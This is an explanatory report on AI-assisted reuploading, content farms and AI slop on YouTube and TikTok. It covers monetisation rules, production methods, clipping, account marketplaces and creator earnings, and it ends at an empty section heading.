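# AI-Assisted Reuploading and Content Farming on Video Platforms, and How Platforms Respond

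## What are reuploading, content farming and AI slop, and how do platforms pay for views?

Large video platforms share advertising revenue with uploaders, and some accounts collect it by reposting other creators' clips or by using software to produce videos in bulk. The YouTube channel Pak Gov Update did both. For its first few months it posted short, amateurish videos about public pensions in Pakistan, the most popular of which drew 18,000 views. Its operator then switched to the trial of the American musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. One of the new videos ran for nearly 30 minutes and combined television news clips with an AI-generated narration. Its thumbnail, the still image that viewers click, was an AI-generated picture of the rapper Jay-Z crying above the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which he never said. Within about two weeks of the switch, the video had 113,000 views. Indicator, a publication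 that investigates online deception, found 26 channels exploiting the same trial with false claims and AI material. Their roughly 900 videos drew nearly 70 million views in twelve months.

A reupload is all or part of another creator's video, posted again with little or no change. A content farm is an operation that publishes large numbers of cheap videos, mainly to earn advertising money. AI slop is the common name for low-quality AI-generated material made in bulk. A faceless channel is one whose maker never appears on screen. These terms describe different things, so a channel can fit all of them or only one.

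Content farms can use real people on camera. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) reported on "ghost creators" who reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democratic politicians in the United States. The network paid gig workers $26 a video to read scripts that a language model had apparently written, according to The Next Web. Conversely, many faceless channels are neither farms nor AI projects. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported complaints from people who work off camera and say that YouTube's measures against slop penalise them too. Not all slop comes from farms, either. Michigan Public (2025) carried an interview with a student who spends an hour or two on each AI video, picks whatever story seems funny, and does it mostly for entertainment, though the money is welcome.

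AI slop is the hardest of the four to define. Internet forums had used "slop" since about 2010 as an insult for lazily made films and other culture before people applied it to AI images. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, describe it as high-volume synthetic material produced quickly and optimised for engagement, but note that there is no consensus definition. Their account draws on a meeting of 20 specialists at Columbia University, whose most persistent disagreements were about the concept rather than the facts. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, studied how people used the term in 516 Reddit posts and comments. Users pointed to distorted bodies, incoherent plots and invented facts, but they also argued over which AI videos counted as slop, so Li and Banks made that dispute part of their definition. Slop is also hard to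 measure. Weedon and colleagues cite a study of written text in which professional editors' judgments of slop were subjective but correlated with usefulness, accuracy and style, and existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce those judgments. A platform would struggle to enforce a ban on something so loosely defined, which helps to explain why YouTube's rules target repetition, copying and spam.

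### Copying and generation as separate scales

In these videos, the amount copied from other people and the amount generated by software vary independently. An uploader can take all, some or none of the footage, words or performance from someone else, and software can produce any amount of what the viewer sees and hears.

A plain reupload involves a lot of copying and no AI generation. YouTube's examples include short videos compiled from other social media sites and downloads that the uploader has not substantively modified. The maker of the YouTube series *Tunnel Vision* found a similar case while searching for an old video from the series. Just below it in the results were near-identical remakes that copycats had stitched together from the original work. TheTVDB's summary of the episode *They stole my work. I tried to find them* (2025) also mentions AI recreations of the series' scripts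 and visuals.

Pak Gov Update is slightly different because it puts a generated voice over copied pictures. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology who interviewed people in this trade, describe a cross-border version. Creators take a popular video from Douyin, the mainland Chinese counterpart of TikTok, mute it, add AI narration in French, Indonesian, Swedish or another language, and post the result on TikTok. The dubbing is clumsy and the subtitles are full of errors, yet many of these videos get hundreds of thousands of views or more.

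Screen Culture and KH Studio made fake film trailers that combined real film clips with AI-generated images and voiceovers, and many viewers mistook them for official previews, according to TechNave's *YouTube finally terminates major channels over AI-generated fake movie trailers*. The OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025) reports that the two channels, one in India and the other in Georgia, had passed a billion views when YouTube terminated them in December 2025.

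Some channels publish fully generated video. One is Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel with 2 billion views, according to Palazon in *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*. Another, Super Cat League, advertised itself as the world's leading "AI Cat Cinema" but left the placeholder for the channel's name unfilled in its description, according to ARY News' *YouTube deletes viral 'AI slop' channels with millions of subscribers*. Other fully generated channels present news. In January 2026, one called Expert News announced the complete destruction of a Ukrainian port. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) documented the network it belonged to, which used synthetic news anchors and machine-written scripts.

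Some videos score high on both scales. In "reskinning", an operator uses an AI tool to replace only the performer in a real creator's video. The Beijing News' *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改，被用于产品推广和诈骗* (2026) summarises a BBC investigation that found a Facebook account with hundreds of clips of a guitarist named "Mila Vasari". There is no evidence that she exists. At least three of the clips reproduced performances by the British guitarist Sophie Lloyd, including her facial expressions. An operator can also copy only the words. Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes an account that had an AI-generated person speak a real creator's exact words.

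The placings below are approximate.

| Case | Copied | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reupload | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Pak Gov Update | Most of the pictures | Voice and thumbnail |
| Screen Culture, KH Studio | Some film clips | Other images and voiceover |
| Bandar Apna Dost, Super Cat League | Little or nothing | Nearly everything |
| "Mila Vasari" | Music, movements, expressions | The performer on screen |

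Content farms are older than generative AI. When YouTube reworded its policy on mass-produced video in July 2025, it noted that such material had never qualified for payment. The policy's examples include slideshows, songs at an altered pitch and readings of other people's web pages, none of which requires a generative model. AI increased the volume by lowering the cost of production, and Weedon and colleagues put the cost of making one more item at close to zero. On TikTok, Tang and Wikström found hundreds of videos of animals doing the same "motorbike dance" from a single template, with some accounts posting dozens of similar videos every day. AI also lets an operator copy a successful video without reusing any of its frames.

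### How a view becomes money

Advertisers pay Google to show advertisements before, during or beside YouTube videos. If a channel belongs to the YouTube Partner Program, which shares advertising and subscription revenue with creators, YouTube keeps part of the advertiser's payment and passes the rest to the channel. For ordinary long videos, the channel receives 55% of net advertising revenue, according to YouTube.

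Creators usually express their earnings as RPM (revenue per mille), the amount they receive per 1,000 views after the platform takes its share. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* explains that RPM is lower than CPM, the price advertisers pay per 1,000 showings of an advertisement, because RPM is calculated after YouTube's share and includes views without advertisements. Suppose advertisers pay a CPM of $10 and half of a video's views carry one advertisement. A thousand views then bring in $5, of which the creator receives $2.75. That is also the RPM, unless the creator has income from subscriptions, memberships or viewers' tips, which YouTube includes in the figure. Longer videos can earn more because YouTube allows advertising breaks in the middle of a video only if it lasts eight minutes or more, and a half-hour compilation of news clips has room for several.

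Advertisements on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, run between videos in a feed and belong to no particular video, so YouTube pools the revenue. Each month it adds up the revenue from the feed, takes out a portion for music licensing, divides the rest among paid creators in each country according to their share of views, and lets each creator keep 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's hypothetical example, 100 million views in one country earn £100,000. A fifth of the Shorts use one music track, and half of the revenue from those goes to music, which leaves £90,000. A creator with 1 million of the views is allocated 1%, or £900, and keeps £405, an RPM of about 40 pence. Views of reuploads and unedited television clips are not supposed to count, but a content farm's view that YouTube fails to exclude earns the same share of the pool as a view of original work.

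Creators also earn a smaller amount from subscriptions. YouTube sets aside 30% of net revenue from Premium, its ad-free subscription, and 60% from the more limited Premium Lite. It allocates this money according to watch time and views, then applies the same 55% and 45% shares.

A channel must qualify before it can receive any of the advertising money. YouTube lists the current thresholds on its eligibility page and the new ones in its notice of changes.

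| Requirement | Until 31 January 2027 | From 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Watch hours on long videos, past year | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| *or* Shorts views, past 90 days | 10 million | 20 million |
| To stay in the Shorts pool each month | No minimum | 10 million views in 90 days |

The higher entry thresholds apply only to newcomers and do not affect the more than 3 million existing members. The monthly minimum for Shorts applies to everyone, and PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, says it turns a one-time entry test into a recurring check. Channels that meet the thresholds can still be rejected, because automated systems and human reviewers then examine the whole channel, which typically takes about a month.

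The audience test is not very demanding for a farm. Pak Gov Update's Jay-Z video alone would have supplied 4,000 hours of watch time if its 113,000 views averaged a little over two minutes each. Reaching 8,000 hours would take an average of about four and a quarter minutes, still a small part of a half-hour video.

### Why an unknown account can reach millions

An account with no followers can find an audience of that size because the large platforms fill much of their feeds by estimating how likely each viewer is to watch, like or share each available video, then showing the most promising ones first, whoever posted them. Li and Banks describe how likes and shares then count as evidence that the viewer wants more of the same. A video that early viewers respond to can therefore reach many people who don't follow the account; a 60-second AI melodrama about a jilted ginger cat has reached 186.5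 million views. A farm that publishes hundreds of cheap videos gets hundreds of chances at this, and the failures cost it almost nothing. The ranking doesn't necessarily favour human work either. Li and Banks cite Facebook's vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, as saying that Facebook treats slop the same as content made by people. Tang and Wikström quote TikTok's own advice to creators, which is to post continuously and not to worry about a big production budget.

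### What a platform can do about a channel

A platform can remove a video or terminate a channel that it objects to. It can also demonetise either, which ends the maker's income from it but may leave the videos online. It can demote it so that fewer people see it, or add a label telling viewers how it was made. Each measure has its own rules, so a video that breaks one set may comply with the others.

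YouTube removes videos and terminates channels mostly under its Community Guidelines, which apply to everyone who uploads. Its stricter monetisation policies apply only to channels that are in the Partner Program or applying to it. Under these policies, YouTube can refuse to pay for borrowed material even when the original creator gave permission and no one has made a copyright claim. Demotion means ranking content lower so that fewer people see it. In November 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told reporters that it was exploring ways to limit the reach of accounts that repeatedly repost other people's videos, according to The Beijing News. Labels depend on the uploader disclosing AI use or the platform detecting it, and TikTok has been expanding its automatic labelling of AI-generated material.

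Screen Culture and KH Studio went through several of these stages in one year. YouTube suspended their advertising revenue early in 2025 amid copyright concerns, then restored it once they agreed to label their videos "fan trailer", "parody" or "concept trailer". The labels later disappeared, and YouTube terminated both channels. YouTube said they had returned to misleading titles and descriptions, heise online's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers* reports. YouTube likewise cited spam, rather than falsehood or the use of AI, when it terminated 20 channels in the "ghost creators" network.

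YouTube can still run advertisements on a demonetised channel and collect the revenue. Its terms allow it to run them on any video, including those of channels that have left the Partner Program or never joined it, and these channels receive no share.

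## How are the accounts organised, and how do they make their videos?

Much of what outsiders know about making these videos comes from people who teach it. In *Monetizing Generative AI*, Niu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 377 YouTube tutorials from early 2024, in which 47 creators showed how to make something with AI and earn money from it. Many of the tutorials dealt with blogs, e-books or T-shirt designs, but the largest group, 106, taught viewers to make "trending videos", meaning clips on popular or educational subjects. Tutorials are evidence only of what their creators recommend, but the same steps appear in studies of working channels and in interviews with the people who run them.

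### From topic to upload

One of the tutorials showed how to make a short children's story. Teachers recommended children's stories, pets, travel, health and motivational quotes as subjects, or "niches", because AI tools can produce videos about them efficiently. They often ignored whether the maker knew anything about the subject. Some makers instead start from a video or channel that is already successful. In another tutorial, the creator watched for new uploads from popular channels and used AI to make short versions for a separate channel.

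For the children's story, a chatbot wrote the script and an image generator drew the pictures, which the maker assembled into a Disney-style video. Such videos commonly use text-to-speech narration. Makers who want real footage use stock clips or take other people's. Niu and colleagues found 34 tutorials, 9% of the total, in which the teacher fed someone else's original work into an AI tool. One teacher made a video about a TikTok trend using clips from other creators' videos, a reworded script and a synthetic voice. Teachers often assured viewers that AI changed borrowed material enough to avoid a copyright penalty, but they had an obvious reason to make the method sound safe.

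In 125 of the tutorials, a third of the total, the teacher had software write an entire factual text and used it without checking anything. One example was a short video about the nutritional benefits of honey and mixed fruit. Someone who works this way can publish false health advice without meaning to deceive anyone.

Software can now make the thumbnail and title too. AIFind's *Best AI Tools for Faceless Video Channels (2026)* (2026), a directory page, lists a service that generates and scores both. The war-news channels studied by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) used thumbnails with bold lettering and dramatic pictures. At least one channel published video descriptions that still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits, which implies that nobody read the descriptions before upload.

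After uploading, creators see which videos viewers respond to and make more like them. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) summarises fieldwork by Tang, Wikström and two colleagues, who studied creators in China between 2023 and 2025. These creators generally hid their identities and working arrangements, and a typical one could produce more than 50 videos a week. They looked for videos that had already gone viral, worked out a formula and tested it before mass-producing videos. They quickly dropped formats that failed.

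The researchers call these people "operators" or "post-creators", because their skill lies in understanding how platforms and production tools work. An operator can discard a format, or a whole style, with little loss, unlike an influencer, who depends on a recognisable personality and a relationship with followers. Tang argues that creativity in this work shifts to testing and optimising. That may overstate the creativity of an account that posts the same dancing animals dozens of times a day, but it explains why two people with the same software can get very different results.

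### What AI made cheaper

Animation and editing used to take most of the time in making an explainer video, and both became much faster in the autumn of 2026. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes a method that spread after Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The model writes a program that draws every frame of an animated video, and a computer renders the program into a video file without using a video-generation model.

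Zou's team has made professional short videos for more than ten years. The team used to spend five days on a five-minute science video built mainly on motion graphics, because it made the effects frame by frame in one program and assembled the video in another. It now makes three to five such videos a day, 15 to 25 times the old pace, and Zou checks each one. If the team drops its professional quality checks and aims only for videos that look good, it can make twenty a day, 100 times the old pace.

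These figures are one experienced team's account of its own work, on a type of video especially well suited to code. A farm that was already pasting a synthetic voice over news clips would save far less time. Judging by the two new speeds, a maker who skips the checks can publish four to seven times as many videos as one who uses the same tools and does them, so checking has become one of the most time-consuming steps. According to Zou and Xu, a person also still chooses what to say.

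The most complete service on AIFind's list handles script, voice, pictures, thumbnail and editing, and starts at $149 a month for 60 minutes of video. That is about $2.50 a minute, or $20 for an eight-minute video. Demand Media, a content farm that published more than 4,000 articles or videos a day in 2009, paid its freelancers $15 to $20 for each piece, according to Zou and Xu. A packaged service is therefore not always cheaper than a badly paid freelancer was, but the operator doesn't have to recruit or manage anyone. Makers who combine free tools themselves can spend almost no money, but it takes more of their own time.

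Chinese micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, cost about a tenth as much to make with AI as with live actors, according to The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined*. More than 50,000 AI-made titles reached Douyin in March 2026. The industry is openly organised and receives local government subsidies, so these figures indicate how far production costs can fall rather than how many content farms there are.

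### Why more videos make selection harder

Zou and Xu argue that this growth in supply weakens the system platforms use to find good videos. In their simplified description, a platform shows a newcomer's video to about 100 people. If it does better than similar videos, the platform shows it to about 500, then to larger groups. These trials use viewers' time, which does not increase when more videos arrive. Suppose a platform can run *T* trial views a day, each trial reveals on average *c* bits of information about a video's quality, and *N* new videos arrive daily. The platform then learns at most *cT/N* bits about each video. If *N* grows a hundredfold, it learns a hundredth as much about each one.

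If good videos became rare, they would make up only a small share of those that pass even an accurate trial. In Zou and Xu's example, 90% of good videos pass a trial and 10% of mediocre ones do. If 5% of new videos are good, about 30% of those that pass are good. If mass production dilutes the good ones to 0.05% of the total, they make up less than 0.5% of those that pass. In their toy model, which has three rounds of trials, the top group is at first almost entirely good videos. If the number of new videos grows tenfold but the number of good ones doesn't change, the good share of that group falls to about 12%. If the added videos are designed to score just well enough in the trials, a threefold increase is enough to cut that share to about 7%.

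All of these parameters are illustrative. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled them one at a time, good videos became a minority of the top group at anywhere from roughly three to forty times the original supply. The model also ignores an account's history, which a real platform can use. Zou and Xu expect platforms to use it to protect accounts that already attract advertisers, while making entry harder for new ones. If they are right, established accounts, which are already bought and sold, will become more valuable to farms.

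### Single operators, studios and sister channels

One person can run the whole process. Mark Lawrence I Garilao created a channel of AI kitten clips and finds the work creative and fun, though critics call such videos spam (MPR News, 2025). Daniel Rusnok ran two faceless YouTube channels alongside a full-time job. He made one by hand and left the other to run without him, as he and Karo describe in *How to Build a Faceless YouTube Channel*. According to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own, can research trends, produce posts and schedule them from a single instruction.

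Many solo operators are ordinary people looking for extra income. Tang and Wikström (2024), in *'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'*, interviewed a Chinese entrepreneur called Xiaonan, who started making AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. He said many of his students were housewives, unemployed people and college students. One creator said some in the trade also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street. A stay-at-home mother preferred the work to driving passengers or delivering food because she could do it at home with a phone.

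A studio divides the same work among paid staff. The "ghost creators" operation that Tani reported on paid performers to appear on camera. Other operators hire editors, and 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* found a market in low-wage video editors from developing countries. Nobody has counted how many farms have employees, and AI has made the distinction between studios and solo operators less useful, since one person can now produce as much as a small team once did.

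Both individuals and studios run several accounts at once, so the number of accounts doesn't show which of the two is behind them. Some creators whom Tang and Wikström studied managed dozens, each aimed at viewers in a different country, an arrangement called an "account matrix". One influencer said that China's short-video market was close to saturation, so creators had to look for viewers abroad. Having several accounts lets an operator earn money from the same video with several audiences and stay in business if one account is lost.

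### The war-news network

The 26 YouTube channels in DFRLab's March 2026 study published political videos in English and Russian, under names with words such as "news", "report" and "fact". DFRLab doesn't explain how it found the first of them, but it argues that the channels formed a single network because of their similarities. Several channels published near-identical videos. Some videos on "Word Power 360" still carried the branding of "Top Stories Now", and the two channels displayed the same thumbnails. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

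Several channels also changed subject in parallel. They concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then moved to Ukraine, and some later covered unrest in Iran. DFRLab considers the pattern consistent with operators testing which conflicts drew the most viewers.

Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels used AI-generated presenters behind digital news desks. Much of the material summarised real events, but the channels mixed in invented ones, such as strikes on military infrastructure in the Polish city of Rzeszów, and presented them in the same neutral tone. None of the channels acknowledged using AI. The only disclosure was a label that YouTube adds by default to machine-dubbed videos.

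Together the channels had 1,965,892 subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, which DFRLab rounds up to "nearly two billion" in its title. One channel accounted for more than a billion of those views, while the smallest had 13 subscribers. Several channels dated from the spring and summer of 2025, but others were years older, one from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that operators had converted the older ones into content farms. Some of the lifetime views may therefore be unrelated to the war.

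Shared video files that carry another channel's branding strongly suggest a common source. Similar names, garish thumbnails and a shift to covering Ukraine are weaker signs of coordination, because unrelated operators could produce all of them by learning from the same tutorials and following the same headlines. DFRLab doesn't identify an operator. It saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the channels belonged to the Partner Program. During DFRLab's research, some channels became unavailable and others with the same features appeared. On 23 March 2026, 23 of the 26 channels were still active.

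Content farms on other platforms also use war as material. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop* that content mills were making thousands of patriotic reels about American troops in the war against Iran.

### Clipping

Some people who repost other people's videos have permission. In "clipping", a podcaster, streamer or brand pays people to cut short extracts from longer recordings and post them on their own accounts. Loeb's *What is clipping and how is it changing social media*, an explainer from a law firm, describes platforms where users join a campaign, make clips and receive a fee per 1,000 views, even if they have few followers. The clips serve as advertising for the client because they can reach people who would never have watched the full recording.

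Clippers copy a recording at its owner's request, and the owner pays them for the views the copies attract. Unauthorised reuploaders don't have the owner's consent and hope to collect advertising revenue that might otherwise have gone to the original, though the resulting videos can be identical. A client who commissions clips can only give permission for material they have the right to offer, so a campaign that uses someone else's broadcast may still infringe copyright. The client's consent also doesn't oblige a platform to share advertising revenue with the clipper.

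Clipping has grown beyond fans with editing software into a business that uses large numbers of freelancers. Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026) profiles Emrah Bayraktar, a 25-year-old from Antwerp who began by posting clips of influencer interviews and earning commission when viewers bought something through a link. He now runs a network of 40,000 freelance clippers and says their average age is between 16 and 24. The AI start-up Cluely hired more than 700 clippers to promote its products. The data company CreatorDB counted 1,820 accounts that had posted clips of six streamers in one month, but its count included both paid clippers and fans.

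Fees vary widely. Michigan Public found an agency offering $1 per 1,000 views for clips of Major League Baseball games and an AI start-up offering $25 for clips about its product. Polymarket, a prediction market, offered 50 cents, with a budget of $70,000, enough for 140 million views. Clippers may receive less on average than the advertised rate. According to Trends.vc, a business newsletter, the marketplace Vyro pays about $3 per 1,000 views and has paid out over $1 million on 2 billion views. At the full rate, those views would have cost about $6 million, so most must have earned less than $3 per 1,000, or nothing.

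It is often hard to tell who commissioned a clip. ListenFirst's *What Marketers Need To Know About The Clipping Economy* explains that agencies post many of the jobs and handle the payments, so clippers themselves may not know who the client is. A platform that finds the same moment on a hundred accounts has even less information about the client. Clippers often upload dozens of copies hoping one will spread, which can look like the work of a spam network. Michigan Public reports that platforms distribute clips widely but also crack down on pages filled with duplicates.

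People in the industry disagree about whether clipping helps the original creators. The streamer Hasan Piker averages about 33,000 views per livestream and more than 700,000 per clip, and the podcaster Ed Elson concludes that clips have become the product rather than an advertisement for it. Lou Paskalis, a marketing consultant, objects that middlemen collect the money and the creator can't earn from the material. His complaint is most convincing when the creator never asked for the clips. A streamer who commissions clips has chosen to give up some control to reach more people, but may still end up worse off if those viewers never go on to watch the full show.

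### Who sells to the farms?

An industry of suppliers grew up around the farms several years ago. A 404 Media reporter started looking into it after seeing Instagram videos that promised $10,000 a month from AI-assisted TikTok pages. At the time, TikTok still called its payment scheme the Creativity Program Beta. The promoters' formula was to place stolen celebrity clips beside footage of the game Minecraft. The investigation found people selling templates, stock clips, AI voices, new TikTok accounts and services for collecting the money. Some of these suppliers are still in business, including Crayo, whose advertised TikTok formats illustrated the investigation. Its plans start at $13 a month, according to AIFind.

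Teachers played a similar role in the spread of AI images on Facebook, which was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for them. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes an Indian influencer, Gyan Abhishek, who explained in Hindi how much a picture of a starving man covered in insects could earn. He put the rate at $100 per 1,000 likes and recommended pictures that attracted Americans, because advertisers pay more to reach them. Others sold guides through the messaging service Telegram.

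People can also buy channels that already have an audience. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) monitored Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, from October 2024 to March 2025. They collected 4,641 listings for YouTube channels, with a combined 823 million subscribers and asking prices totalling $160.4 million. They found that 1,024 of the channels, 23% by their calculation, changed their name and handle so completely that nothing connected the new channel to the old one. One channel with 1.19 million followers went from posting entertaining facts, made mostly with AI, to posting political news.

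Subscribers mostly stayed after such a change, and on average their number grew. That makes an old channel useful to anyone who wants viewers quickly. Not all the buyers were content farmers; one sports page became a musician's page. The researchers identified AI-generated material on about 11% of the repurposed Fameswap channels, compared with 2% of an ordinary sample. These shares are estimates, because the researchers used a language model to sort the channels and people checked only a portion of the results. Asking prices are a poor guide to the size of the trade. Only 1,590 Fameswap transactions, covering all kinds of accounts, had a disclosed price, and they totalled $1.16 million, or $731 each on average. Private deals would add an unknown amount.

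A successful farm makes money for its operator and usually for the platform. Li and Banks point out that the major platforms fund slop through their creator payments while developing their own AI video tools. An operator earns advertising revenue only if a channel qualifies for payment and attracts viewers. Suppliers who sell courses, software subscriptions or second-hand channels take less risk, because they keep the fee even if the buyer's channel fails.

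Some people both farm content and teach others to do it. Xiaonan charged for access to a chat group where he shared prompts, headlines and hashtags, and he sold classes with two partners. He told more than 1,000 viewers of a live-streamed tutorial that he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in one month, a claim that also advertised the classes. Niu and colleagues list unverifiable income claims among the main problems with the tutorials they studied. Those tutorials had attracted 22.4 million views, so teaching people to farm was also a way to gather an audience. Only 93 of the 377 tutorials mentioned programmes that share advertising revenue, while 181 recommended earning commission from product links.

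The people who respond to such promises may have very little to invest. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reproduces a real request to an AI agent from a "complete" beginner who wanted a faceless YouTube channel, made entirely with free AI tools, that would earn money within two months. The beginner had a data connection, a basic video editor and no budget, and wanted the videos to be helpful and follow YouTube's guidelines. Someone with no budget can add to a teacher's view count but can't pay the teacher much.

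Other customers pay a great deal for courses on making money from AI-generated media, which have cost as much as 9,980 yuan in China, according to Xiong in *The Robot Next Door*, a personal newsletter. Xiong also repeats a report that Li Yizhou, the best-known seller of AI courses there, took in 175 million yuan over three years. Li's courses covered AI in general, so we can't tell from that sum how much would-be video farmers spend. No study has compared their spending with what the farms earn.

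## How much do they earn, and how much of what people watch is theirs?

People who teach content farming often promise that making many videos is enough to succeed. In a Brookings (2026) discussion of AI videos for children, a speaker summed up their advice as "Just make them at scale and something will trend". A farm can make money this way only if its occasional successes earn more than all its videos cost.

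### The arithmetic of a farm

A farm's expected profit is

*N* × *p* × *V* × RPM ÷ 1,000 − *N* × *c*

where *N* is the number of videos, *p* is the chance that any one of them becomes a hit, *V* is the number of views a hit gets and *c* is the cost of making one video. For simplicity, the formula assumes that videos that aren't hits earn nothing.

An imaginary farm makes 300 videos a month at $2 each, or $600 in total. If 1% of them reach a million views each, the farm gets 3 million views from three videos. At an RPM (revenue per 1,000 views) of $0.05, those views earn $150 and the farm loses $450. At an RPM of $2, they earn $6,000 and the farm makes a profit of $5,400.

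Actual RPMs vary about as widely. TheWrap's *Creatorverse*, an entertainment trade newsletter, puts the average for YouTube Shorts at less than 20 cents and TikTok's standard rate at roughly 10 cents to $1, before bonuses. Some creators report $3 to $6 for ordinary YouTube videos. These figures are rough, since the newsletter doesn't cite a dataset. It also reports that views from English-speaking countries are worth more. The most complete service on AIFind's list would provide about 48 seconds of video for $2, and an eight-minute video would cost $20. The table applies these numbers to the same 300 videos and three hits.

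| Format | Cost per video | RPM | Three hits earn | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts | $2 | Under $0.20 | Under $600 | A loss |
| TikTok | $2 | $0.10 to $1 | $300 to $3,000 | −$300 to +$2,400 |
| Long YouTube videos | $20 | $3 to $6 | $9,000 to $18,000 | +$3,000 to +$12,000 |

The long videos look best even though they cost ten times as much, but that row uses the same chance of reaching a million views as for the short ones, which is probably too generous. A farm breaks even when *p* equals 1,000*c* ÷ (*V* × RPM). A farm making $2 Shorts at an RPM of 20 cents needs one video in 100 to reach a million views, while one making $20 long videos at an RPM of $3 needs one in 150.

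Making more videos doesn't improve the expected profit on each one. At an RPM of $2, the imaginary farm makes an average of $18 per video whether it publishes 30 or 300. At $0.05 it loses an average of $1.50 per video, so publishing more increases the loss. But volume does make income more reliable. If each video has an independent 1% chance of becoming a hit, someone who makes 30 a month has a 74% chance of getting no hits, while someone who makes 300 has a 5% chance. The larger operation can therefore cover its costs in most months even though 99% of its videos fail. In practice the chances aren't independent, because videos from the same template tend to gain and lose popularity together, and a penalty against a channel affects every video on it. High volume also lets an operator test many formats and keep the best ones, which raises *p* over time.

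The formula also assumes that the platform pays for the views. At 3 million views a month, the imaginary farm would get about 9 million in 90 days, just short of the 10 million Shorts views that YouTube currently requires of new channels. Unless it qualified through watch hours on long videos, the farm would earn nothing from advertising. Splitting its output among several channels would leave each one further from the threshold.

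YouTube is also testing a payment that depends less on hit videos. Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026) describes a monthly bonus for creators who upload on a consistent schedule, with additional money tied to views. The pilot is invitation-only and limited to selected Partner Program members in six countries. If YouTube extended it widely, a channel that can upload every day at little cost would easily meet the schedule, though YouTube would still have to accept the channel.

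Content farms can earn money from more than advertising. TheWrap reports that makers of short videos seem to earn most of their money from brand deals and online shopping. A farm can also post product links, and it can sell a channel once the channel has an audience.

### What named creators have earned

Few people who make these videos have disclosed what they earn. In August 2025 the American broadcaster NPR interviewed Mark Lawrence I Garilao, the maker of the AI kitten clips and then a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines. MPR News' *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views*, which carried the interview, quotes him as saying he made $9,000 in May 2025, his best month. That was more than a year's salary in the kind of entry-level job he expected after graduating. The figure is his own, and the article doesn't mention any payment records.

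Garilao makes one or two clips a day and spends an hour or two on each, so a month's work takes roughly 30 to 120 hours. In May he therefore earned roughly $75 to $300 an hour, before software costs. He attributes the good month to adding characters from "Italian brainrot", a set of AI-generated memes that includes a shark in Nike sneakers. If his clips earned TheWrap's average rate for Shorts, he would have needed more than 45 million views that month. That is plausible for a channel with nearly 500 million total views, but it would have been an exceptional month. One of his clips, in which the kitten's father is stuck in a pool of slime, has more than 2 million views. At the average rate, it would earn less than about $400 if most of those views came after the channel qualified for payment.

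The best-documented earnings are those of Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old American who left university in 2020 and runs five active YouTube channels. *This 22-year-old college dropout* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that his network brings in $40,000 to $60,000 a month and costs about $6,500 a month to run, mostly for small salaried teams. Those amounts come from Davis, but Fortune also reviewed screenshots of his analytics and recent payment records from AdSense, Google's advertising payment system. It puts his gross revenue at about $700,000 a year, near the top of the range he gave.

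Davis says his videos average about 2 million views a day, or 60 million a month, so he earns about 67 cents to $1 per 1,000 views. That is well below the $3 to $6 that some creators report for long videos. He also publishes Minecraft videos for children, compilations and celebrity gossip, which may bring the average down. His most lucrative channel, "Boring History", publishes documentaries of up to six hours for people to fall asleep to. Anthropic's Claude generates the scripts and visuals, and another AI service supplies a calm British voice. A finished video can cost as little as $60, so it would recover its cost without going viral, after about 90,000 views at 67 cents per 1,000 or 20,000 views at $3 per 1,000.

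Davis also tries to keep people watching longer with tricks that take almost no effort to add. He has flashed a spider on screen for a split second so that viewers rewind to check what they saw, and misspelled words so that they pause to correct him in the comments.

The profits attract competitors. Davis says his worst career mistake was a promotional video showing how he made the history documentaries with TubeGen, software that his business partner built. Within days he saw scores of imitators. He expects individual creators to have until about 2027 to make meaningful profits from long AI-generated videos, after which media companies will be able to outspend them. He describes one such company that found a profitable Second World War niche and began uploading three times a day, at an estimated cost of more than $300. In the formula, such competition reduces both the chance of a hit and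 the number of views a hit gets. Davis also sells an online course, so he benefits from publicity about his income, but the payment records make his claims more credible than most.

Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, makes animated AI animals and sing-along songs for a channel called Suno Kids TV. She told The New York Times that this had become her full-time job. The Times investigation, reprinted by The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), doesn't give her income.

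These people were all successful enough to be interviewed, so their earnings can't be taken as typical. A large following doesn't guarantee much income. Aaron Parnas, a journalist with 4.8 million TikTok followers, told TheWrap that he had earned nothing from TikTok's creator fund in about six months and that "just the longform stuff on YouTube" really paid.

### Kapwing's survey of the top channels

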